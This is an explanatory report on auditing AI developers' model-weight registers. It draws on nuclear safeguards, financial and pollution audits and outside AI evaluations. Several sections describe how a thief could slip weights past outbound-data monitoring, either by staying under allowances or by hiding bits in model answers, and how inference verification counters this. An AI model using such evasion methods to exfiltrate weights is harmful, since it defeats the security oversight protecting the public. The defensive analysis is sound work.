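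Sampling makes sense when each check takes a person's time, but software can search all 400 locations at once. If each held 100 terabytes and the software read each at one gigabyte per second, the whole search would take about 28 hours. The PCAOB gives three examples of when auditors might examine everything: there are few items and each is valuable, the risk is significant and a sample wouldn't give enough evidence, or software can apply the test to the whole population. Model weights fit all three, so an automated scan is better than a sample for weights on connected storage.

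Human auditors should spend their time on the checks that software does badly. They still have to open the safe that holds offline backup disks, read some of the test transcripts that staff marked as harmless, and interview approvers. They can reasonably do this work on a sample, with a higher sampling rate for the more hazardous tiers.

A full scan can still miss a copy. The IAEA distinguishes the chance of selecting a faulty item from the chance of recognizing it as faulty, and detection depends on both. If the software recognizes a disguised copy only 80 percent of the time, scanning all 400 locations gives an 80 percent chance of finding a single hidden copy. Repeating the same scan won't help much, because it will probably miss the same file for the same reason. The company can measure this weakness by having auditors hide a few harmless files, some compressed and some encrypted, and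 counting how many the scan finds.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

Nuclear plants have to account for material that is far more awkward to count than files. They divide their sites into areas and calculate a balance for each one over a fixed period. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the material unaccounted for, PB the stock at the beginning, X what came in, Y what went out, and PE the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 290. It should have 110 left. If staff measure only 102, then 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which it can't rule out someone making a bomb.

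The 8 kilograms may be measurement error rather than missing plutonium. Plutonium in a plant is often a liquid or a powder, and every measurement of it is slightly off. The IAEA expects a combined standard error of about 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, which is about 2 kilograms for a plant that handles 200 kilograms and about 4 kilograms for one that handles 400.

Inspectors therefore set a threshold and investigate only when the figure exceeds it. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing, and errors are normally distributed, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors. With a standard error of 2 kilograms, that is 3.3 kilograms. A true loss of 8 kilograms is 2.36 standard errors above that threshold, so inspectors would detect it about 99 percent of the time. With a standard error of 4 kilograms, the threshold rises to 6.6 kilograms, only slightly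 below the loss.

| Standard error | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, with 5% false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 99% | 95% |
| 4 kg | 64% | 37% |
| 8 kg | 26% | 9% |

The IAEA generally keeps its false alarm rate low, at around 1 percent, because each false alarm means investigating a loss that never happened. At that rate, a large plant could lose enough plutonium for a bomb and its accounts would usually still look normal. This is one reason inspectors also use seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

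Measurement error matters much less for countable items, such as sealed fuel rods. For these, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem, even if only a clerical mistake.

### A stolen copy leaves nothing missing

Auditors can count files exactly, as they can fuel rods. The developer in the earlier example has 80 copies of its model, and auditors can confirm each one by its hash. If their count differs from the register by even one copy, measurement error can't explain the difference.

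The comparison fails for theft. Plutonium accounts are designed to detect the shortfall that a theft leaves. But someone who steals weights makes an 81st copy and takes it away, so the company still has 80 copies with correct hashes. A perfect count of the weights therefore can't show that nobody has stolen them.

The count is still worth doing because it reveals lost backup disks, altered files, and extra copies that staff have left on the company's own systems, where they may be easier to steal. But if a company told its board that "all 80 copies are accounted for", the board would be wrong to conclude that the model was safe.

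A count would also have missed the contractor breach of Mythos Preview that *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes, because no copy moved.

### Balancing outbound data

To steal weights over a network, a thief has to send them out, and a company can measure what it sends. The balance looks like this:

unexplained data = all data sent − (answers to users + approved transfers + other known traffic)

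The figure for total traffic should come from equipment at the edge of the network that the servers can't control. The figure for legitimate traffic should come from separate records, such as billing. If both figures came from one server, an intruder who controlled it could make them agree.

Unlike the count of files, this balance is never exactly zero. Computers resend lost data and exchange routine messages, and different systems measure traffic in slightly different ways. The company therefore has to allow for some unexplained data, and the allowance determines how fast a thief can remove data unnoticed. If it is 20 gigabytes a day, a thief can take two terabytes of weights in 100 days, or the 8-bit version in 50.

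The allowance has to cover the whole company, because a thief who could use ten connections, each with its own 20-gigabyte allowance, would finish in ten days.

Adding up the daily figures also helps. Suppose the daily figure is normally zero on average, with a standard error of 10 gigabytes. A thief who takes 20 gigabytes a day raises each day's figure by only two standard errors, which is easy to dismiss. After ten days the thief has taken 200 gigabytes. Random errors partly cancel out, so the standard error of the ten-day total is only about 32 gigabytes (10 × √10), and the total is now more than six standard errors above normal. The company could catch the theft after losing a tenth of the model. The IAEA also keeps cumulative totals of unaccounted-for material and watches for diversion in small amounts. But adding up the figures doesn't help with systematic errors. If a meter reads 5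 gigabytes too high every day, the error in the total grows as fast as a real leak of the same size would.

Developers may already have much of the equipment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical frontier company using public documents and assumes that it limits outbound data and monitors centrally for anomalies. An auditor would have to check whether a given developer does either. Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft for the highest security level, ask for both an accounting of the data leaving the areas that hold weights and a hardware cap on it. The cap would still limit losses if the monitoring failed. They add that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave, and suggest reducing that output, for example by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers cross the boundary.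 Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted disks, so the balance would need to include every disk that leaves the building.

Like output caps, this balance does nothing to protect something as small as a list of software flaws.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls a server could avoid creating unexplained traffic by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's answers, for instance by choosing between two equally natural words to represent a 0 or a 1. All the traffic would then look like normal business.

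*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the answers themselves. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and software picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should pick almost exactly the same tokens. Small rounding differences between machines cause a few mismatches even when nothing is hidden. An intruder hiding data in the answers has to pick other tokens, and the second computer can calculate how unlikely each choice would be on an uncompromised server. Checking a finished answer takes less computing time than writing one, because the model can process all of its tokens at once.

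The team tested this on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On one of the largest, hidden data could still use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

This is promising, but it assumes that the intruder hasn't also taken over the computer that does the checking. It doesn't cover theft from backups, and it wouldn't stop a model that revealed its own weights as part of its intended behavior. The tested models are also much smaller than the ones a thief would most want.

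The value of a delay depends on what the thief wants. Rinberg and colleagues note that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be worth having. New models appear every few months, so a commercial rival might well lose interest. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't need the latest model. A version without refusals would be about as dangerous after 200 days as on the first day, unless defenses had improved.

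### Balancing keys and transfers

Key use is easier to balance than outbound data because it consists of separate events, which can be counted without allowing for measurement error. If a company encrypts its weights, a server has to request the decryption key each time it loads them. Suppose the key-management system released the key for V6 1,000 times last month, and the logs show 985 normal server starts and 12 approved copies. The remaining three releases should have an explanation.

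The keys that let people use a model need a different check, which compares how each key was used with the work its owner was assigned. A contractor whose job is to rate 200 answers a week shouldn't generate 20,000, or use a model that isn't part of the assignment. This check might have exposed the contractor access to Mythos Preview sooner, although a careful intruder could stay within a normal workload.

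The number of files sent should equal the number received. The IAEA matches shipments from one site with receipts at another and reports the results to governments twice a year. A developer can match its file transfers daily using signed receipts. If a file has a receipt but no record of being sent, someone bypassed the sender's log.

All these balances depend on accurate logs, so an auditor should first check that an approved copy of a harmless file appears in every record where it should.

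### Announced and surprise counts

Auditors can announce a count or arrive without warning. Notice helps with a full count because custodians have to fetch disks and explain what they hold. Staff will also tidy up beforehand, which improves the register but may remove evidence. The PCAOB warns auditors that people may carry out a procedure differently when someone is watching.

The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of most routine inspections at sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and at least a week's notice elsewhere. It may also make some inspections without notice. A day is a short time to move plutonium safely, but a fast connection can transfer two terabytes of data in about half an hour, and deleting the data takes even less time.

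Nuclear inspectors also guard against "borrowing", in which one site lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. To prevent this, they visit both sites at about the same time. A developer hiding an unregistered copy would want it to go uncounted, and so would move it to a site that the auditors had already checked. Scanning every site at the same time makes this much harder.

The IAEA has another method that would suit AI companies. Operators of fuel fabrication plants report their operating data in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates, so operators can't easily prepare records to match a visit. An AI developer could similarly send its auditor a hash of the whole register every evening, which wouldn't reveal what the company holds. If the auditor arrived on Thursday, the company would have to produce a register that matched Wednesday's hash,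 so nobody could add a forgotten model after the auditor arrived.

Surprise audits also have a drawback, because security staff should refuse a stranger who demands immediate access to the most sensitive servers. It may be better to agree on the auditors and dates in advance and keep the locations secret until the last moment.

### How often to count

The right interval between scans depends partly on how long a discrepancy lasts. If a researcher makes an unregistered copy on a random day and deletes it five days later, a monthly scan has about a 17 percent chance of catching it and a weekly scan about 71 percent. A daily scan should find it if the software can recognize the file. Access logs could reveal the copy even after it was deleted.

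The IAEA also considers how quickly a thief could use the material. It estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon parts takes seven to ten days, while spent reactor fuel takes one to three months, and it plans its inspections to detect a loss in time. Model weights need no conversion, so a thief with suitable hardware could be running a stolen model within hours, and even a daily count couldn't be relied on to give a useful warning. The outbound and key balances therefore have to run continuously, and counts are for keeping the register accurate.

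A sensible schedule would be a daily automated scan for weights, a monthly reconciliation of everything on the register, and at least one full count a year that includes offline disks and locked rooms. Auditors should attend the yearly count. Watching a company count its stock is a standard part of financial auditing, and under the PCAOB's *AS 2510* an auditor who gives an opinion without doing so has to justify that opinion.

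Holdings will change during the count, so auditors can start from the last confirmed figure and apply the logged changes. If there were 80 copies on Monday, and staff made six and destroyed two by Friday, there should then be 84. If a scan takes more than a day, the software should compare each location with the log when it reads that location. Otherwise a file that moves during the scan could appear twice or not at all.

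### Signed hashes and hardware attestation

A computer can digitally sign a hash to show that the hash came from that computer and that nobody has altered it since. Auditors can then confirm remotely that Site 3 reported the right hash for V6 at noon. But the signed hash doesn't prove that Site 3 still had the file at noon, because a computer could store the hash, delete the file, and keep signing the old result.

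To prevent this, the auditor can send a new random number and ask for the hash of that number combined with the file. The computer can't prepare the answer in advance, so something has to read the whole file again. The auditor needs a trusted copy to check the answer against, perhaps one that stays inside the company. Even then, Site 3 could pass the question to Site 4 and return Site 4's answer, which is the digital form of borrowing. The test also can't rule out other copies, however well it proves that one exists.

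Hardware attestation deals with part of this. A chip signs a statement of which software it is running, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. An auditor could use such statements to confirm that a particular machine gave the answer and was running the approved software with its logging intact.

Current hardware falls short of what the most demanding users need. Thiergart and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend partly on a separate processor, and that commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. This is a serious gap if the auditor doesn't trust the company, which has physical access to its own machines. Attackers might also be able to leak data by combining operations that are each allowed. Better chips take years to develop, so for now Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of new chips on delivery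 to confirm that the attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned code.

Standards are at an early stage too. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists weight integrity checks and model attestation among the topics a future US standard should address. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) says work remains on how companies could verify that they meet a given security level. RAND's SL3 standard, published that August, specifies many of the controls, but an auditor who wants to rely on attestation still has to decide what counts as adequate proof.

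Attestation also covers only the machines that take part in it. A disk in a drawer can hold a complete copy of V6 but has no chip to report it, so someone still has to search for such disks in person.

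## What self-reporting and outside inspection have found in other fields

Outside inspectors cost money, slow people down and could leak secrets, so they are worth having only if they find things that insiders miss. External audits of AI developers are too new to have much of a record, but other fields have decades of experience. Few things inspected in those fields are as easy to copy as a file, so some of the lessons apply to AI better than others.

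### Defense contractors who graded themselves

The US Department of Defense contractually requires its contractors to protect the sensitive but unclassified information it shares with them. At first it let them vouch for their own security. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that compares security rules across US industries. The deficiencies included missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and poor protection of the information itself.

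The department then changed its approach and issued a final rule for its certification program in October 2024. As of 2025, many contractors needed an assessment by an independent body to stay eligible for contracts.

In the early years of HIPAA, the US law that protects patient records, the government relied mainly on health care organizations to assess themselves and rarely audited anyone without a complaint or a reported breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread noncompliance, including many organizations that lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

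Both cases are good evidence that self-reports overstate compliance, but they don't establish why. Small health care providers said they lacked the expertise to complete the required risk assessments, so some of the wrong answers were probably honest mistakes. Frontier AI developers have large security teams and might make fewer such mistakes. Neither case shows how much outside certification improves security. The 2019 audits revealed a problem with the old system before the new one was introduced.

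The findings about controls apply directly to AI, since a missing login check exposes model weights as easily as it exposes a weapons drawing. But the Defense Department had some idea of what each contractor should be protecting, because it had handed over much of the information itself. An auditor of an AI developer would not have this advantage, because the developer creates its own holdings and nobody outside has a list of them. An assessor could confirm that every login required two proofs of identity and still never learn about an unregistered checkpoint.

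### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

An outside auditor may not be much use if the company can replace them with a more lenient one. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit yearly audits by outside firms, which the factories choose and pay. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state could decertify dishonest auditors. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while properly measuring the pollution from a textile plant, the most common type, cost an estimated 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

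Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a remedy, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in a randomized trial covering the audits of 2009 and 2010. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid the more accurate auditors more.

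Toward the end of the trial, the colleges rechecked plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found 59 percent of them over it. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| Soot and dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | According to auditors | According to rechecks |
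|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with assigned auditors | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5 percent for assigned auditors.

Both groups in this trial had outside auditors, so it doesn't prove that outsiders are better than insiders. It measured what happens when outside auditors become independent of the company and know that someone may check their work. No group of plants audited themselves, so the trial can't show whether the old external audits were any better than self-reports.

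Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants that hadn't hired them, so the auditors' character doesn't explain the difference. The researchers can't say which change mattered most, because plants got all of them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

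About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at the others. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so plants just over it had little to fear from an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They caution that over a longer period the recheckers might start colluding with the auditors.

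The finding about incentives should apply to AI, because it concerns how auditors behave when their income depends on the client. Rechecking is harder to copy, because someone may delete an unregistered file within ten days, while a chimney will still be there. A second team could work from saved logs instead, or it could hide harmless unregistered files and see whether the auditors report them. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and it may be hard to find even a handful that understand frontier AI and can be trusted with access to the weights.

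### Checking the paperwork for drugs that didn't exist

At the end of 1937, the accounts of the US drug company McKesson & Robbins listed about $70 million of inventory and unpaid customer bills. About $19 million of this did not exist, according to the American Institute of Accountants (1939). The company's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, ran the fraud with three of his brothers, two inside the company and one outside it. All four used false names.

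According to its records, the company bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who stored them until a sales agent shipped them to customers abroad. The suppliers and the agent were fronts, and the customers were real firms that had made no such purchases.

The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had worked for Coster's companies for 14 years. They compared the stock lists with the company's own records and received forged letters in the suppliers' names confirming how much stock each supplier held. The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, but the auditors spent only about 3 percent of that time, roughly 630 hours, on the two units where the fraud took place. Those units held about 30 percent of the reported assets.

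The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US companies' financial reports, held hearings on the case. Its findings, summarized in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), were awkward for the whole profession because the auditors had largely done what the standards of the time required. Price, Waterhouse argued that no practical system could defeat a conspiracy led by a company's own president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of trying.

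The SEC accepted that auditors could work from samples, but it thought alert auditors should have caught a fraud this large. It pointed out that checking every transaction would only have meant reading more fictitious documents. Inspecting the inventory would have worked much better. Until about 1935, the imaginary drugs were supposed to be in the company's own plant in Bridgeport, where auditors could have checked for them.

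The accounting profession then made physical stock checks a normal part of audits, along with writing to customers to confirm what they owed. The PCAOB counts its stock requirements among the oldest in its current standards. The SEC also wanted shareholders to elect auditors nominated by directors who weren't company officers. Coster or his comptroller had always chosen the auditors. Gujarat's reform went further by also stopping the plants from paying their auditors.

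Insiders helped expose what the outside auditors had missed. The company's treasurer did some of the investigating, according to Time's *trade drug mystery*. So even a long series of outside audits can be less useful than one suspicious employee who has access to the accounts and someone to tell.

Physically checking inventory would help less at an AI developer, where the main worry is models missing from the register rather than fictitious entries on it. The SEC's point about documents applies better. If the same staff control the register, the approvals and the storage logs, auditors could find that all three agree perfectly and still learn very little.

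The supplier letters are also a reason to be careful with confirmations. Suppose an outside evaluator writes that it has deleted its copy of V6, the example developer's version without refusals. The evaluator is a real organization and probably honest, but it may have forgotten a backup. The letter is some evidence, but an auditor should also check that the evaluator can no longer get the decryption key.

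### Smallpox in a cold room

An international agreement allows only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to hold samples of smallpox virus (The Washington Times, 2014). On July 1, 2014, US government staff found six vials labeled as the virus in a laboratory near Washington. The US drug regulator, the FDA, occupied the laboratory and says staff found the vials during a clean-up and inventory before a move (FDA, 2016). They were among 327 unclaimed vials in cardboard boxes in the corner of a cold storage room.

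The smallpox vials appeared to date from the 1950s, and the laboratory had passed from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the FDA in 1972, according to CIDRAP's *Decades-old smallpox samples turn up in federal lab*. The FDA had therefore occupied the laboratory for 42 years without knowing the vials were there. The transfer may be part of the reason, since each agency could have assumed that the other had checked the cold room.

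Outside inspectors had not found the vials in all that time. The official stocks are in liquid nitrogen freezers, but these vials were in an ordinary cold unit, so an inspector who looked only in the usual places would have missed them. Staff found them during the move, when someone had a reason to open every box.

The FDA then announced a sweep of all its common cold-storage facilities around the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014). The NIH planned to search all its laboratory space. Reardon's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* (2014) quotes a virologist, Jahrling, who doubted that this would be enough, because disorganized scientists might have put samples in unexpected places decades ago and "you could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it".

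Records of such discoveries may also be incomplete. One expert told Reardon that in the past, people who found old virus samples would probably have sterilized them. That would have removed the danger but left no public record that the inventory was wrong. An AI researcher who found an old helpful-only model on a shared disk might similarly delete it to avoid an awkward conversation. This is worse than sterilizing a vial, because there may be other copies, and the deleted file might have helped to locate them. A company should make it easy to report such a file and avoid punishing whoever finds it.

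Pathogens resemble files more closely than plutonium does. Someone with suitable equipment can take a tiny amount of virus and grow more, so a complete count of vials doesn't rule out theft. In this case, the vials labeled as infectious were sealed glass and still intact, which is good evidence that nobody had taken any of the contents. A forgotten checkpoint has no seal, so to find out whether anyone had copied it, auditors would need access logs going back to the day it was saved, and the company may have deleted those long ago.

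Files are easier to search than freezers, but AI companies could also use moves to find unregistered files. A developer changing data centers could transfer only the files on its register, then require someone to explain any that remain before it wipes the old disks.

### How outside inspection fails

Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, covering industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and payment cards, and interviewed 17 experts. They concluded that without robust independent checks, even well-intentioned organizations may not fully meet their obligations. They also found many outside checks that worked badly.

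The payment card industry uses automated scans to help check the security of companies that handle card data. When independent researchers tested the scanning tools, some did not consistently detect known flaws. As a result, companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to scanning a developer's storage for model weights, where a certificate based on a bad tool might discourage further checks.

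Health care regulators had too few people. HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, and at one point the government had 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000 organizations. A 2024 review also found that the audits were too narrow to properly assess the protection of electronic records. The number of organizations would be less of a problem in AI, because only a few companies train frontier models. But AI audits might also be too narrow if they covered only released models.

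The US government's approval program for cloud services couldn't keep up with applicants. The delay became a risk because some federal agencies got around the program by using unapproved services. An AI company that wanted to use a new model straight away would be similarly tempted to bypass external inventories if each one took months.

Rules can also go out of date, and legal powers can expire. An independent review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants found the standards no longer relevant to them. AI guidance would go out of date much faster. In 2023 the law behind the chemical program expired, and the agency running the program lost the power to enforce it.

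Even with enough staff and current rules, an inspection can become a box-ticking exercise. Some of the experts Mitch and colleagues interviewed liked detailed rules because they were clear, while others thought they were too rigid. One said that companies complete the prescribed steps and assume they are secure. For example, a rule requiring a fence around a university building that contains dangerous chemicals makes little sense on an open campus, where locks on the building would do more good. An AI developer could similarly meet a requirement to "maintain an inventory" by producing a list that nobody has checked against what is on its disks.

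More flexible rules set a goal and let each organization decide how to meet it. This avoids pointless requirements, but organizations may choose measures that are too weak, and auditors have to judge what is good enough. For a register, it would make sense to specify which things must have an entry but let the company decide how to find them.

Self-reports can still be useful when inspectors treat them as leads. US nuclear plants must report performance figures and security-related events, and the regulator directs inspections toward plants with repeated or serious problems. But an AI company that reports no discrepancies might not be looking for them.

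### What nobody has measured

Mitch and colleagues say they could not reach firm conclusions about which regimes produce the best security because there was too little public data on how secure the covered organizations were. This is a serious limitation, since they go on to propose several possible regimes for AI developers. Their evidence supports the claim that independent checks find noncompliance, but it doesn't show how many thefts those checks prevented or whether the money would have been better spent on guards and software.

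Thefts are too rare, and too often secret, to settle the question at a handful of AI companies. It would be easier to measure whether outsiders find unregistered files that insiders miss. The company could have its own auditors and an outside team search the same storage separately, without sharing results until both had finished. If insiders find a number of unregistered copies A, outsiders find B, and C copies are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

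N = (A × B) / C

For example, suppose insiders find 12 copies, outsiders find 10, and six are the same. The estimated total is 20. The two teams have found 16 different copies, so about four are probably still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones.

The estimate assumes that the two teams find copies independently, which won't be quite true. Both teams will find the obvious copies, and both may miss a disk in a drawer, so the real number missing is likely to be higher than the formula suggests. The estimate would also be rough with so few copies. But the four copies that only the outsiders found would be direct evidence of what the company's audit had missed.

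## Bringing in an outside auditor

Comparing what insiders and outsiders find is useful only if the outsiders can search where they need to and report what they see. If the company picks the auditors, decides where they look and can block their report, it may still learn something from them, but nobody else can rely much on the result. The company and the auditors settle most of these terms before the audit starts, so a bad agreement can ruin the audit.

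### Setting the question

An existence test checks that every listed copy exists, so a company with dozens of unlisted copies on its disks could still pass. The question should therefore also call for a completeness test, which checks that every copy is listed. Brundage and colleagues warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, an auditor might check the best-known model and never look at checkpoints, research versions or versions tuned for particular customers.

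Before anyone sees results, the agreement should state the audit's question, the period it covers and what would count as a failure, so that neither side can shift the standard afterward. The agreement should also let auditors widen the search in response to what they find. For example, if they discover an unlisted checkpoint on a researcher's server, they will want to look at that researcher's other servers.

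The company can reasonably refuse a search with no limits. Auditors of a register don't need to read legal advice, and staff need to know when the audit will end. But the auditors should list every exclusion in their report, so that readers don't assume they found nothing in areas they didn't examine.

### Four levels of assurance

The agreement also has to specify how confident the auditors need to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), though they describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

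| Level | Time and cost | Access | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface; a few internal documents | The company's statements and the auditor's own tests |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; computing records; staff in several departments | Mostly what the auditors gather themselves, from samples |
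| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems, decisions and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring and a detailed account of computing power |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Evidence that should hold up even if the company is trying to cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing they saw no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. The auditors still have to assume that the areas they didn't sample resemble the ones they did, and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

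Auditors at AAL-3 may examine anything. They should catch most concealment, including large secret training runs, though a company that had tampered with the monitoring could still fool them. AAL-4 draws on arms control and is meant for cases where one side assumes the other will cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general because auditors can already do it and it adds to a company's self-assessment. For the leading developers, whose models are the first to pose the greatest risks, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. They expected it to be ready by early to mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

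### What an auditor could say about a register

The company in the earlier example has 400 storage locations, four of which hold an unregistered copy of a model. An AAL-1 auditor could test the versions on the register and check that the company's documents agree with each other, but could only repeat the company's claim that the register is complete.

An AAL-2 auditor could search some of the locations and report, for instance, that a random 40 of the 400 contained nothing unlisted. A search of that size would miss all four copies about two-thirds of the time. Even a full automated scan would need a complete list of locations.

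At AAL-3, auditors add compute accounting, which tracks how the company used its chips. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so a large gap in the records could reveal a model that isn't on the register. Compute accounting works much less well for other holdings, because training the refusals out of a finished model takes comparatively little computing power and copying one takes almost none. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data center on a USB stick. AAL-3 auditors could therefore be fairly confident that there was no unlisted major model, but they would need storage scans and access logs to say much about an unlisted copy or helpful-only version.

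AAL-4 auditors could say that the register was complete even if the company had tried to hide something, unless it had used a method of evasion that nobody had anticipated. They could give little assurance about copies that left the company before their monitoring began.

Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers who report things the auditors have missed. This is an AAL-4 method, but it seems worth using much sooner, because an employee may know of a copy that no scan would find, and asking takes little effort.

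### Choosing and paying the auditor

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to independence. The trial in Gujarat suggests this concern is justified, since auditors there reported far more honestly when the plants neither picked nor paid them.

Even if payment doesn't depend on the findings, an auditor may worry about losing the next contract. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as at risk when more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees come from one client. To stay under 15 percent, an AI auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size, which would be hard to find because only a few companies train frontier models. It could take on other kinds of work, but selling consulting to the same companies would create a new conflict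 of interest.

Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They don't pick one, because there is little evidence about which works best. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and they want waiting periods for people who move between the auditor and the company. A recent employee could still help as a specialist with a narrow task.

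METR's standard policy is to take no payment from companies for this kind of assessment, though it accepts free use of their models. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it can afford to turn down fees.

A company can reasonably reject an auditor who also works for a rival or has poor security. It shouldn't be able to keep rejecting auditors until it gets a lenient one. To prevent this, an outside body could offer three qualified names and let the company reject one, with a written reason.

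### Agreeing access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops or other hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models.

NDTV describes this as the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact their reports. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

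Auditors checking the register can count files and compare hashes without knowing how the models are designed, so withholding the design would matter little. Withholding customer data could matter more, because a model tuned for one customer, or a transcript with instructions for a weapon, might be stored with that customer's records. If most auditors can't see those records, the company should let at least one specially vetted person examine them.

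The company can also refuse to let anything hazardous leave its premises, since attackers target auditors too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. To limit what any one person could leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

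To protect the auditors' independence, the company should let them interview staff in private and run their tests unobserved. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should report the refusal and assume that what they would have found was unfavorable. Financial auditors already do something similar.

### Nine weeks on the February risk report

METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report is an example of an outside audit with a low level of access. The review began on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a nonpublic supplement and a shared channel for questions. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and published the review on May 8. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

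Anthropic based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent. METR also pointed out that the survey's title and wording might have led people to give low answers, and that Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

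The argument had another gap. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was very low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically, for example by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments, while humans still chose the direction.

METR agreed with the "very low" rating but concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is a good argument for letting auditors use outside evidence, because an auditor limited to the company's report could not have determined whether the rating was right.

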